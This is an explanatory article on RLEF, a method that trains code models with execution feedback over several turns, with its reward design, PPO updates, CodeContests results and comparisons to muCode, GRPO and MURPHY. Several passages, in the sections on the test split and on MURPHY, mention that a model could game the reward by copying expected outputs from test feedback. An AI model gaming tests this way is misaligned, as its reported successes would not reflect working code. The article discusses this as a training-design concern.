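# RLEF: reinforcement learning from execution feedback for code models

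## How RLEF trains a code model

Reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF) trains large language models to write programs and to correct them after a failed test. During training, the model writes a program, a computer runs it on a few example tests, and a text report of any failure goes into the conversation for the next try. After at most three tries, a larger set of hidden tests determines whether the attempt earns a reward. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in *RLEF* (2024). They tried it on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems that DeepMind released with its AlphaCode system in 2022. Training raised the share of test problems that their larger model solved from 27.5% to 40.1%.

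Gehring and colleagues posted the paper in October 2024, revised it in February 2025, and published it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025. By then they had dropped their claim of new state-of-the-art results from the abstract. Their plain-language summary for the conference acknowledges that separate work on reasoning models had also brought significant gains on coding questions.

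### Why repair did not pay

Programmers seldom get a hard program right the first time. They run it, read the error and fix it, and a language model could do the same. But each repair uses a response that the model could have used to write a fresh program, so the fair test is whether repair solves more problems than fresh attempts do with the same number of responses.

Having a model repair its failed programs often did no better than generating the same total number of programs from scratch. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using three models and two sets of Python problems. On the harder set, GPT-4's pass rate with ten fresh programs and one repair for each failure was 1.05 times its rate with twenty fresh programs. With two fresh programs and ten repairs each, it was 0.97 times the rate with 22 fresh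 programs. At small budgets the gains were tiny or absent. The model had to explain what was wrong with its program before repairing it, and Olausson and colleagues suspected that this step was the weak one. When human programmers wrote the explanations for GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

A year later Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, re-ran three published systems that debug their programs or "reflect" on failures. None was significantly more accurate than a much simpler method, which asks GPT-4 again after a failed test, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. Two of the systems cost over 50% more than this method, and the third cost over 50 times as much. The researchers used problems from HumanEval, which are fairly easy, and left open whether debugging might help on harder tasks.

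The experiment with human explanations suggests that a failed program and its error message are useful despite these two results, since the same failed programs became much easier to fix once somebody had diagnosed them properly. Gehring and colleagues concluded that models were bad at using automatic feedback and that training them inside the feedback loop would fix this.

### One rollout from start to finish

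A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem. It opens with the problem statement and a request for a Python solution. The model responds with a program, and the system runs that program on the *public tests*, whose inputs and expected outputs the model may see. (There are few of these. Problems in the CodeContests validation and test sets have between one and seven, and the median is one.)

If a public test fails, the system adds a message to the conversation. For each failed test, the message gives the input and either the expected and actual outputs, an error trace, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory. The message then includes the words "Give it another try" and a reminder of how to format the code. No person or second model explains the bug. The next prompt contains the problem and all earlier programs and feedback.

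The rollout stops when a program passes every public test or when the model has given its third response. Only the last program is run on the *private tests*, which the model never sees. If that program passed the public tests but fails a private one, the model is not told about the failure and cannot try again.

Gehring and colleagues show an example from their trained 70-billion-parameter model. The problem is to find the largest possible remainder a mod b, given whole numbers l and r, where l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. The best choice is to set a to r and b to just over half of r, or to l if l is larger. One public test contains four cases.

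The model's first program printed half of r, rounded down, whenever l was small enough relative to r. That is correct when r is odd but one too high when r is even. For l = 8 and r = 26, the program printed 13, and the feedback showed the correct answer, 12 (26 mod 14).

In its second response, the model replaced the formula with a loop over every b from l to r. The loop gives correct answers, but one of the four cases has l = 1 and r = 999,999,999, and the authors estimate that the loop would take about two minutes on it. The feedback this time was only that execution took too long.

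The third program went back to the halfway point but calculated the remainder there instead of assuming it, and it passed the public and private tests. This example was hand-picked, so it illustrates the loop but isn't evidence of how often repairs go this well.

The RLEF paper gives two reasons for keeping public and private tests separate. First, the feedback contains the expected outputs, so a model rewarded on the public tests alone could learn to copy those outputs into its next program. Second, running a full test suite after every response can take a lot of computation. The split does not address weak private tests, and the paper's other printed example hints at that problem. The accepted program in that example has three nested loops, which would need more than a quadrillion steps on the longest lists the task allows, 200,000 numbers.

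### The reward

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next response a probability. The *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. Training makes responses that lead to high rewards more likely.

In RLEF, the task reward r for a response is:

- +1 if the rollout ends there and the program passes all tests, public and private;
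- −1 if the rollout ends there and the program fails any test;
- −0.2 if the response comes earlier and contains no valid code;
- 0 otherwise.

The reward gives no partial credit, so a program that fails one private test out of a hundred gets the same −1 as a program that crashes at once. Rewards are also not discounted, so success on the third response counts for as much as success on the first. The −0.2 is a small penalty for invalid code in responses before the last one, added because the models sometimes produced such code in early experiments.

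Training then subtracts a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model drifts from the one it started as (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The full reward is

R = r − β · log[ π(a | c) / ρ(a | c) ]

where a is the response, c is the conversation before it, π is the model in training, ρ is the starting model and β is 0.05.

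The formula goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, the reward came from a second model that imitated human judgments, and the penalty served partly to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which that model's judgments were valid. RLEF gets its reward from running tests instead. Gehring and colleagues keep the penalty because it also preserves some variety in the responses and holds the policy near its starting behaviour.

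RLEF changes how the penalty treats length. A language model outputs tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum over tokens, so long responses get large penalties. If a program has 400 tokens and the log ratio is 0.1 for each, the product form deducts 0.05 × 400 × 0.1 = 2.0, which is the entire gap between the rewards for success and failure. A program of 100 tokens with the same log ratio per token loses only 0.5.

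That would push the model towards short responses, especially in the turns before the last, which earn no positive task reward to offset the deduction. RLEF therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its logarithm is an average instead of a sum, so the deduction becomes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 at either length. This constrains the model only loosely. It would lose 0.1 of reward on a response only if it made its tokens about seven times as probable, on average, as the starting model did.

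### Judging each turn

A single verdict at the end leaves open which response deserves the credit. RLEF handles this with a *value function*, a second language model that predicts the reward still to come. It starts from the same kind of pretrained model as the policy, with the output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. (GRPO, a rival algorithm, does without this second model and compares several attempts at the same problem.)

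The *advantage* of a response is the reward that actually followed, minus the prediction made just before the response:

Aₜ = (Rₜ + Rₜ₊₁ + … + R_T) − V(cₜ)

Here t is the turn, T is the last turn, and V(cₜ) is the prediction from the conversation so far. The table shows the calculation for an invented rollout, using assumed predictions and omitting the KL penalty.

| Turn | What happens | Reward | Sum of rewards from here on | Prediction | Advantage |
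|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid code | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Valid program fails a public test | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Program passes all tests | +1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Oddly, the response with no code gets the largest advantage, 1.1, because the prediction at that point was low and the rollout ended in success. A single rollout cannot show that the success came despite the first response; that takes many rollouts. A valid first program followed by the same success would have had an advantage of 1.3, and this difference of 0.2 gradually discourages invalid code. If the third program had failed instead, the three advantages would have been −0.9, −1.0 and −1.4, with the most negative on the last turn, where the prediction was highest.

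The formula above comes from the February 2025 version. In the October 2024 version, Gehring and colleagues wrote the advantage as the reward of the current turn alone minus the prediction. Taken literally, that formula would give the second turn in the table an advantage of zero, and a useful intermediate program would get no credit for the success it led to. The main solve rates are identical in the two versions, so the change probably corrected the notation rather than altering the algorithm.

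A language model picks tokens, so the policy has to learn at the level of tokens, but the value function could make a prediction either after every token or once per turn. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off for multi-turn conversations. If every token counts as a separate decision, learning is slow because the learning signal has to travel back over a very long chain; one token-level method took more than ten days on a task in the paper's experiments. Treating a whole response as one decision shortens the chain, but the number of possible decisions is then enormous.

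Much like ArCHer, RLEF judges whole turns but trains the policy on individual tokens. Its value model predicts future reward once per turn, from the last token of the prompt, and every token in the response shares one advantage. RLEF is simpler in that it uses the rewards the rollout went on to earn, while ArCHer trains another model to estimate how good a particular response is. Gehring and colleagues report that pairing a turn-level value model with a token-level policy worked better in early experiments than using tokens for both or turns for both.

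### Updating the policy

Each update makes the tokens in a response more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Deciding how large the update should be is harder. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to take several training steps on each batch, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this with the basic method often leads to "destructively large policy updates". Their algorithm, PPO, limits how much the policy changes.

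Let q be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy before the update. PPO maximises the average of

min[ q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ]

where "clip" forces q into the given range. With ε = 0.2, the value RLEF uses, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If the advantage A is +1, the objective improves as q rises to 1.2 and then goes flat, so there is nothing to gain from pushing further. If A is −1, it goes flat once q has fallen to 0.8. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. With A = −1 and q = 1.5, the unclipped value of −1.5 applies, and the full pressure to undo the mistake remains.

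On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues found that policies trained with this clipping scored 0.82 on average, compared with −0.39 without any limit. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

RLEF adds one correction because some of its machines generate rollouts while others train, so the copy of the model that wrote a response may be slightly out of date by the time of the update. It multiplies q by the token's current probability divided by its probability under the copy that wrote it, capped at 1. Tokens that the current policy has become less likely to produce therefore count for less, and no token counts for more. The value function learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared gap between its predictions and the rewards that followed. A similar clip of 0.2 limits how far a prediction can usefully move at once.

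### Settings and hardware

The starting models were Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1 Instruct models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They could already follow instructions and write decent code, so training skipped a preparatory round of fine-tuning. Training used 12,659 of the 13,328 training problems in CodeContests, after 669 that lacked public or private tests were discarded. (The first version of the paper gives 115 discarded problems, for missing public tests only.) Unless a problem set its own limits, each program had 10 seconds per test and 1 GB of memory.

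Each round of training collected 1,024 rollouts and made four updates of 256 sequences each. The learning rate was 0.0000002, and the models generated at temperature 1.0, which leaves their sampling probabilities unaltered. The 8B model had 12,000 updates and the 70B model had 8,000. If each sequence is one rollout, that is about 3.1 million and 2 million rollouts, or roughly 240 and 160 per problem. The models were tested every 800 updates, and the final version of each was the one that did best on the validation problems.

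A training run took about 20 hours on 288 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model, or around 5,800 and 46,000 GPU-hours. In both cases, more than half of the GPUs (160 and 1,280) only generated responses, which the others used for training.

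## The authors' experiments on CodeContests

Gehring and colleagues tested RLEF on 165 competitive programming problems that they had kept out of training. They used another 117 problems, the validation set, to choose settings. They trained three models: the 8B version of Llama 3.0 and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. All programs were in Python. The scores date from 2024 or earlier, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for judging what current models can do.

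The test problems all come from the competition site Codeforces. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that DeepMind split the dataset by date. The training problems were public by 14 July 2021, and the test problems appeared after 21 September 2021. This kept the test problems out of AlphaCode's training data, but the pretraining text of Llama models released in 2024 may well include those problems and people's solutions to them. Such a leak would probably raise a model's scores both before and after RLEF, so it is a bigger worry when comparing RLEF with other systems than when measuring the gain from training.

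### Counting responses

Li and colleagues also defined the score that the RLEF paper uses, the n@k solve rate. It is the percentage of problems a system solves when it generates k programs per problem and submits n of them to the hidden tests. The system may use the public tests to choose which programs to submit, and it solves a problem if any submission passes all the hidden tests.

Suppose a model writes five programs for each of two problems. On problem A, two of the five pass the public tests, and one of those two is correct. On problem B, all five are wrong. If the model may submit only one program per problem, it has a 50% chance of solving A and no chance of solving B, so its 1@5 score is 25%. If it may submit two, it will solve A, and its 2@5 score is 50%.

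In the RLEF experiments, every turn counts as one of the k responses in an n@k score. A 1@3 score therefore means one submission from either a single rollout of up to three responses or, for single-turn generation, three independent programs. For multi-turn generation, 10@100 means ten submissions from about 33 rollouts. This compares repair with fresh attempts at the same response budget, where repair had often failed to do better.

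Counting every rollout as three responses is a little rough as a measure of compute. It overstates the compute used by a rollout that succeeds on its first response. But a third response takes more compute to generate than a first one, because the model has to read two earlier programs and their feedback.

### Scores before and after training

The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after RLEF.

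| Model | Budget | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 1@3 | 4.1 → 12.5 | 3.2 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1@3 | 8.9 → 17.2 | 10.5 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1@3 | 25.9 → 37.5 | 27.5 → 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10@100 | 21.7 → 29.8 | 24.8 → 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10@100 | 50.2 → 54.5 | 50.3 → 54.5 |

On the test set at 1@3, RLEF improved the 70B model by 12.6 points, or about 21 of the 165 problems, and the newer 8B model by 5.5 points, or about nine problems. It raised the older 8B model's score from 3.2% to 12.1%, above the 10.5% that the newer 8B model scored without RLEF. Gehring and colleagues suggest that RLEF could partly replace instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests) on tasks that a computer can check.

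With 100 responses, the 70B model's gain on the test set shrinks to 4.2 points. The authors attribute this to reduced diversity. Kirk and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which makes repeated attempts less useful. That explanation is plausible, but these scores don't measure diversity across rollouts, and a simpler one could also apply: given 33 tries, the untrained model already solves many of the problems that the trained one solves in a single try. On the validation set, the 8B model's gain barely shrank, from 8.3 points at the small budget to 8.1 at the large one.

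The paper gives two figures for its main result, the trained 70B model's score on the test set. The tables give 40.1%, but the text twice gives 38.0%, once when comparing the model with AlphaCodium and once in an appendix. At 38.0%, the gain from training would be 10.5 points instead of 12.6, and the model would still beat the earlier systems on the test set.

### How it compares with earlier systems

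Gehring and colleagues compared their models mainly with three systems that spend many more responses on each problem.

DeepMind trained AlphaCode's models on code from GitHub and then on CodeContests. For each problem, AlphaCode generates a large number of programs, half in Python and half in C++, and discards the roughly 99% that fail the public tests. It then groups the rest by how they behave on further inputs and submits at most ten, starting with one from each of the largest groups.

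AlphaCodium leads an unmodified model through a fixed series of steps. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, had GPT-4 describe the problem, explain the public tests, rank two or three possible approaches and invent six to eight extra tests. GPT-4 then wrote a program and repaired it against both sets of tests. One solution takes 15 to 20 model calls, so five solutions take about 100.

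*MapCoder* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024) prompts a model in four separate roles to recall similar problems, plan, write code and debug it. When debugging fails, the model moves to its next-best plan. With GPT-4, this took an average of 19 calls per CodeContests problem.

| System | Model | Budget | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | AlphaCode 9B | 10@1,000 | 13.3 |
| AlphaCode with clustering | AlphaCode 41B | 10@1,000 | 16.4 |
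| AlphaCodium | GPT-4 | 5@100 | 29 |
| MapCoder | GPT-4 | 1@19 | 28.5 |
| No RLEF | Llama 3.1 70B | 1@3 | 27.5 |
| RLEF | Llama 3.1 8B | 1@3 | 16.0 |
| RLEF | Llama 3.1 70B | 1@3 | 40.1 |

Much of RLEF's lead over these systems comes from its starting model. Before any RLEF training, Llama 3.1 70B nearly matched both GPT-4 systems with only three responses. With 100 responses and ten submissions, it solved 50.3%, far more than AlphaCodium's 29% with 100 calls and five submissions. In tests by Islam and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 12.1% without MapCoder's steps, and MapCoder more than doubled that score. RLEF raised its starting model's score by a smaller factor, about 1.5, but from a much higher base. None of these papers tested MapCoder or AlphaCodium on Llama 3.1, which would have been a fairer comparison.

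The evaluations also differ in smaller ways, so a gap of a few points between papers means little. MapCoder's score covers 156 test problems instead of 165. Ridnik and colleagues report 12% for GPT-4 with a direct prompt and five submissions, while Islam and colleagues report 18.8%, using a later version of GPT-4 and a different prompt. Ridnik and colleagues also warn that papers may treat time limits, rounding and problems with several valid answers differently.

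The 70B model's single-rollout win over AlphaCodium also depends on the set of problems. On the validation set, AlphaCodium's 44% (on 107 problems) beats the trained model's 37.5%, although AlphaCodium uses over thirty times as many responses. The comparison with AlphaCode 2, DeepMind's successor to AlphaCode, is even less exact. DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on undisclosed problems, so Gehring and colleagues estimated its validation score at 34.2% from a claim that it needs about 10,000 times fewer samples than AlphaCode.

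Comparing the same Llama model before and after training avoids all of these problems and is the better evidence for the method.

### Better first tries or better repairs?

A model could get a higher multi-turn score by repairing its programs or by writing better ones initially. To separate these effects, Gehring and colleagues scored each model with three independent programs and again with one three-turn rollout. The table shows the test-set results.

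| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

(The 27.4 for the untrained 70B model differs slightly from the earlier 27.5 because this comparison used 20 rollouts per problem, not 200.)

Without RLEF, feedback changed scores by only about a point, lowering them for the 8B model and GPT-4o and raising them for the 70B model. After RLEF, the multi-turn setup raised the 8B model's score by 6.3 points and the 70B model's by 9.8. For the 70B model, about a third of the overall gain (4.1 points of 12.7) also appears without feedback, which the authors attribute partly to practice on competition problems. The 8B model got worse at single-turn generation, so its whole gain on this set depends on having several turns.

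The 8B model's results differ on the validation set, where its single-turn score rose from 9.4% to 16.2%, almost as high as its multi-turn score of 17.2%. The 70B model's single-turn score hardly changed on those problems, from 25.6% to 25.8%, while its multi-turn score rose by 11.6 points. The validation and test sets have only 117 and 165 problems, so the gain itself is clearly more certain than how it splits between writing and repairing code.

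The authors counted errors on the public tests over 20 rollouts for each of the 282 validation and test problems. The trained models' first programs gave fewer wrong answers than the untrained models' but ran out of time more often. The trained models then recovered from every type of error more reliably.

The trained models also changed more of the program between turns. The untrained models made minimal edits and often returned the program unchanged after a message pointing out its error. Repeating a program wastes a response, which helps explain why repair had compared so badly with fresh attempts. Some of RLEF's gain could therefore come from just trying something different.

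### Feedback from the wrong problem

To test whether the trained models were using the content of the feedback or only trying different programs, Gehring and colleagues gave them feedback from an unrelated problem. After a program failed, the system picked an incorrect solution to another problem, ran it on that problem's public tests, and showed the model the resulting errors. The rollout still ended as soon as the model's program passed the real public tests, so receiving feedback still indicated that the program had failed, but the feedback gave no useful information about why.

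With random feedback, repairs became much less successful. The authors then compared pass@1 (the chance that a single rollout ends in a correct program) and pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten does) at different turn limits. Random feedback lowered pass@10 only slightly, but it also lowered pass@1, and that loss grew with the number of turns allowed.

The difference between the one-rollout and ten-rollout results makes sense if the models both vary their programs and use feedback to repair them. Even with useless feedback, they keep producing varied programs, and over ten rollouts one of them is often right. Real feedback makes each rollout more likely to succeed. So the models do make targeted repairs, but with enough attempts, varied guessing could also solve most of the problems they solve this way.

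One weakness of the random feedback is that it can mislead the model as well as deprive it of information. A message about inputs that don't belong to the problem might lead the model to make wrong changes, which may account for some of the drop in pass@1. Telling the model only that its program had failed would have been a cleaner control.

With real feedback, the models' pass@1 also kept rising as the turn limit rose past the three used in training. A higher limit allows more responses, so the authors then compared rollouts of different lengths using the same total number of responses, with ten submissions per problem. After RLEF, rollouts of up to three, five or ten turns all beat independent programs, and five turns did best.

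Before RLEF training, the 8B model mostly did best in this test when it generated independent programs. The 70B model already did better with three or five turns, except when few responses were allowed, where single-turn generation was competitive. Repair could therefore help before RLEF, at least for a large model allowed many responses.

### Which parts of the method matter

The authors tried several alternatives to RLEF and several versions of it with a part removed. These are all test-set scores at 1@3.

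| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Few-shot prompting | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| Multi-turn training without execution feedback | 10.9 | – |
| Single-turn training plus a repair model | 12.6 | – |
| RLEF with a token-level value function | 13.7 | – |
| RLEF | 16.0 | 40.1 |

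Few-shot prompting means putting examples of successful repairs into the conversation. It made both models worse.

For supervised fine-tuning, the 70B model without RLEF training attempted each training problem 100 times. The authors kept the 313,639 rollouts that ended in a correct program, roughly a quarter of the total, and trained models to imitate the final response. This gave small gains on the validation set and none on the test set. One likely reason is that the 70B model was poor at using feedback, so its correct rollouts contained few good repairs to imitate. RLEF, by contrast, collects new rollouts as the model improves and learns from failures as well as successes. Fine-tuning helped more when it started from Llama models without instruction tuning, but even the 70B version reached only 10.9%.

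Single-turn reinforcement learning rewards the model for one program and never shows it feedback. This helped the 8B model very little. More surprisingly, it raised the 70B model's score in multi-turn use from 27.5% to 32.9%, over 40% of the gain from full RLEF, although the training included no repair. Gehring and colleagues think the training built on the weak repair ability the model already had. Multi-turn training added the remaining 7.2 points.

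The last three alternatives used only the 8B model. For one, the authors trained a second 8B model to repair programs. They collected 1.48 million failed programs from single-turn training, paired each with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem, and trained the model to produce the correct solution from the failed program. Using this model for the second and third responses gave 12.6%. The correct solution might use a completely different approach from the failed program, so this training taught the model to replace programs at least as much as to repair them. It is a fairly weak baseline for comparison with a single model that learns both to write programs and to repair them.

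Training without execution feedback lowered the score to 10.9%, barely above the untrained model's. This fits with the random-feedback test, but the model also had to write three programs every time, even if its first had already passed the public tests. Some of the loss may therefore come from replacing correct programs with wrong ones.

Finally, the authors replaced the value function's single prediction per turn with one per token, which gave 13.7%. This supports judging whole turns, but full RLEF scored only 2.3 points higher, or about four problems.

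Gehring and colleagues report no repeated training runs for any of these setups. Each score averages many rollouts from one trained model, which reduces the effect of luck in generating programs but not in training. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, and without repeated runs we can't tell by how much. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because the 70B model's 12.6-point gain is large and three different starting models improved. The ranking of the alternatives that scored between 10% and 14% is much less certain.

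### Easier problems and other kinds of work

The authors also tried the trained models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python exercises with extra tests. The models received no further training for these exercises. The original tests supplied the feedback, in a slightly different format from the one used in training, and the extra tests helped determine the score. The table shows 1@3 solve rates before and after RLEF.

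| Model | Setup | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single-turn | 65.3 → 67.5 | 58.3 → 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-turn | 63.9 → 69.5 | 60.5 → 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Single-turn | 73.2 → 78.6 | 66.9 → 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Multi-turn | 75.0 → 80.4 | 70.2 → 72.2 |

Multi-turn scores rose by 2.0 to 5.6 points, so training on competition problems did carry over. The 8B model's single-turn score fell again, this time on MBPP+, and its benefit from feedback grew on both MBPP+ and HumanEval+. For the 70B model on HumanEval+, however, multi-turn generation added 1.8 points both before and after training. Its improvement there came from writing better programs, with no sign that it had become better at using feedback.

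These exercises are still short, self-contained Python problems that come with tests. Every training run used CodeContests and a Llama model, so the experiments can't show whether RLEF would work as well on other kinds of tasks or with other model families. Gehring and colleagues point out that their setup only improves one solution to one problem, and they leave larger tasks that a model must break into parts to future research. Much ordinary programming also starts without tests. For such cases, the authors suggest combining RLEF with automatic test generation, which they did not try.

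## Comparisons with other ways of training on test results

Gehring and colleagues tested RLEF against prompting systems and simpler versions of their own training method. Most rival ways of training on execution feedback appeared later, and their developers rarely ran RLEF for comparison, partly because of its cost. The evidence is therefore indirect, showing which parts of RLEF other researchers kept or replaced and how well their versions worked.

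### Test results as rewards

CodeRL (2022), PPOCoder (2023) and RLTF (2023) rewarded code models for passing tests before RLEF did in 2024. According to *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025), CodeRL also trained a second model to judge programs token by token and a "code repairer" that worked from one failed program, while PPOCoder gave extra reward to programs whose structure matched a reference solution. RLEF's reward is simpler because it depends almost entirely on whether the tests pass. RLEF added test results as text that the model reads between attempts, and it trains one model both to write programs and to repair them.

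RLEF belongs to a family of methods that researchers now call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program checks each answer, rather than a model trained on human preferences. The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name with its Tülu 3 models in November 2024, a month after the RLEF paper. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose training used test results as rewards for code. Most RLVR training is single-turn, while RLEF is multi-turn.

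SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method from 2024, also trains a model to correct itself, but without execution feedback. The model gets two attempts and must judge for itself whether its first answer was wrong, whereas an RLEF model receives feedback showing that its program failed and on which test. SCoRe therefore suits situations where tests can't be run while the model is in use, but the model's task is harder.

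### μCode: imitation instead of reinforcement learning

Jain and colleagues think reinforcement learning over several turns is more complicated than the task requires. Their method, μCode, is based on the observation that a program's correctness depends only on the problem, not on earlier failed attempts. The model can therefore recover from any number of failures with a single correct response, a property they call *one-step recoverability*.

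If that is so, early mistakes don't compound. In their analysis, the gap between the trained model and an ideal one grows at most in proportion to the number of turns, T, whereas it can grow with T² in tasks where a mistake is hard to undo. The model can also learn to imitate the best known program at every turn, so training doesn't require working out which early response led to a later success.

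Training repeats four steps:

1. The current model attempts each problem over several turns, and the system records every program, its feedback and whether it was correct.
2. A second model, the verifier, learns to give correct programs higher scores than incorrect ones. It sees the problem and one program, but none of the earlier attempts.
3. For each problem, the verifier picks the highest-scoring program recorded so far.
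4. The first model learns to produce that program from every point in the recorded rollouts, whatever failed programs and feedback came before.

In use, the trained model can write several programs per turn. The system ranks programs that pass the public tests above those that don't and breaks ties with the verifier's scores.

The recoverability argument is correct about what is possible, but it doesn't account for what the model knows. A model that doesn't already know the answer may need an error message to find it, as in the earlier remainder example, where one failure exposed a wrong formula and the next a slow loop. Like the training of the separate repair model that Gehring and colleagues tried, step 4 may also teach the model to replace programs instead of repairing them.

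Jain and colleagues trained Llama models on only 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Their main baseline imitates whole rollouts that ended in a correct program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within three turns.

| Model | Programs per turn | Test set | Untrained | Imitating successful rollouts | μCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | MBPP | 38.9 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
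| 1B | 1 | HumanEval | 29.3 | 33.5 | 35.4 |
| 1B | 5 | MBPP | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| 1B | 5 | HumanEval | 34.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| 8B | 1 | MBPP | 58.9 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | 1 | HumanEval | 60.4 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| 8B | 5 | MBPP | 68.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| 8B | 5 | HumanEval | 61.2 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

μCode consistently beat imitation with the 1B model, by one to three points. With the 8B model the results were mixed, and with five programs per turn the two methods were within a point of each other. Most of the benefit of writing five programs came from the public tests. For the 1B μCode model on MBPP, choosing among the five at random gave 37.9%, choosing by public tests gave 49.8%, and adding the verifier gave 50.7%. The verifier helped more on HumanEval, where it raised the score from 39.0% to 41.7%.

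Jain and colleagues did not compare μCode with RLEF. They tested μCode with small models on easy exercises, so their results don't show whether single-step rewards would be enough on competition problems, where a model is less likely to find the right program without help.

### GRPO and MURPHY

RLEF's value function takes up memory and needs training of its own. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, replaces it with a simple comparison. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of each answer is

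A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update then uses the same clipping as PPO. If one of four programs receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful program gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

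The simplest way to use GRPO over several turns is to give every response in a rollout the same advantage, based on the final result. This treats all failed programs on the way to a success alike, even if one exposed the bug and another didn't help. To distinguish between these failures, *MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of programs. The model writes eight programs for a problem. Each failed program goes into a new prompt with its feedback, and the model writes eight revisions. Two turns produce up to 72 programs per problem. Each program's score is the share of tests it passes.

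The method then passes scores back up the tree. Under its maximum rule, a program gets the higher of its own score and the best score among its descendants. GRPO compares the adjusted scores within each group of programs written from the same prompt.

Here is an invented tree with three first programs and two revisions of each failure.

| First program | Own score | Revisions | Adjusted score | Advantage before adjustment | Advantage after adjustment |
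|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0, 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.22 | 0.71 |
| C | 1.0 | None needed | 1.0 | 1.22 | 0.71 |

Program B passes the fewest tests, so ordinary GRPO would discourage it most. But one of its revisions solves the problem, so the maximum rule gives B a positive advantage. Program A passes more tests than B, but none of its revisions solves the problem. B's two revisions form their own group, with advantages of 1 and −1. A's revisions all score the same, so they provide no training signal.

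Under the maximum rule, a single lucky revision is enough to give B as much credit as C, which was right the first time. Ekbote and colleagues also tried averaging a program's own score with the mean score of its revisions, which would give B only 0.4 and restore the order C, A, B. The maximum rule did better in their tests, by about one point with Qwen3 1.7B and by five to ten points with OLMo 2 7B.

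The MURPHY paper compares its method with plain multi-turn GRPO and μCode, using three small models trained on 1,000 problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within three turns.

| Model | Test set | Untrained | Multi-turn GRPO | μCode | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | HumanEval | 46.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | MBPP | 29.6 | 33.6 | 31.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | HumanEval | 80.1 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
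| Qwen3 1.7B | MBPP | 53.9 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | HumanEval | 93.5 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MBPP | 70.9 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 73.3 |

The MURPHY paper reports a gain of up to six points over earlier multi-turn methods, which matches its OLMo result on MBPP. On HumanEval, both rival methods made OLMo worse than it was before training, so MURPHY's 6.2-point gain over the untrained model is the fairer figure there. With Qwen3 4B, MURPHY led the best rival by about 1.5 points on these easy exercises. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, it led by just over four points on both medium and hard problems after five turns.

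Ekbote and colleagues left RLEF out of their experiments because of their compute budget, so these results don't show that MURPHY is better than RLEF. During training, MURPHY uses the same tests for feedback and reward, so a model could copy expected outputs from the feedback. Gehring and colleagues separated public and private tests in RLEF to prevent this.

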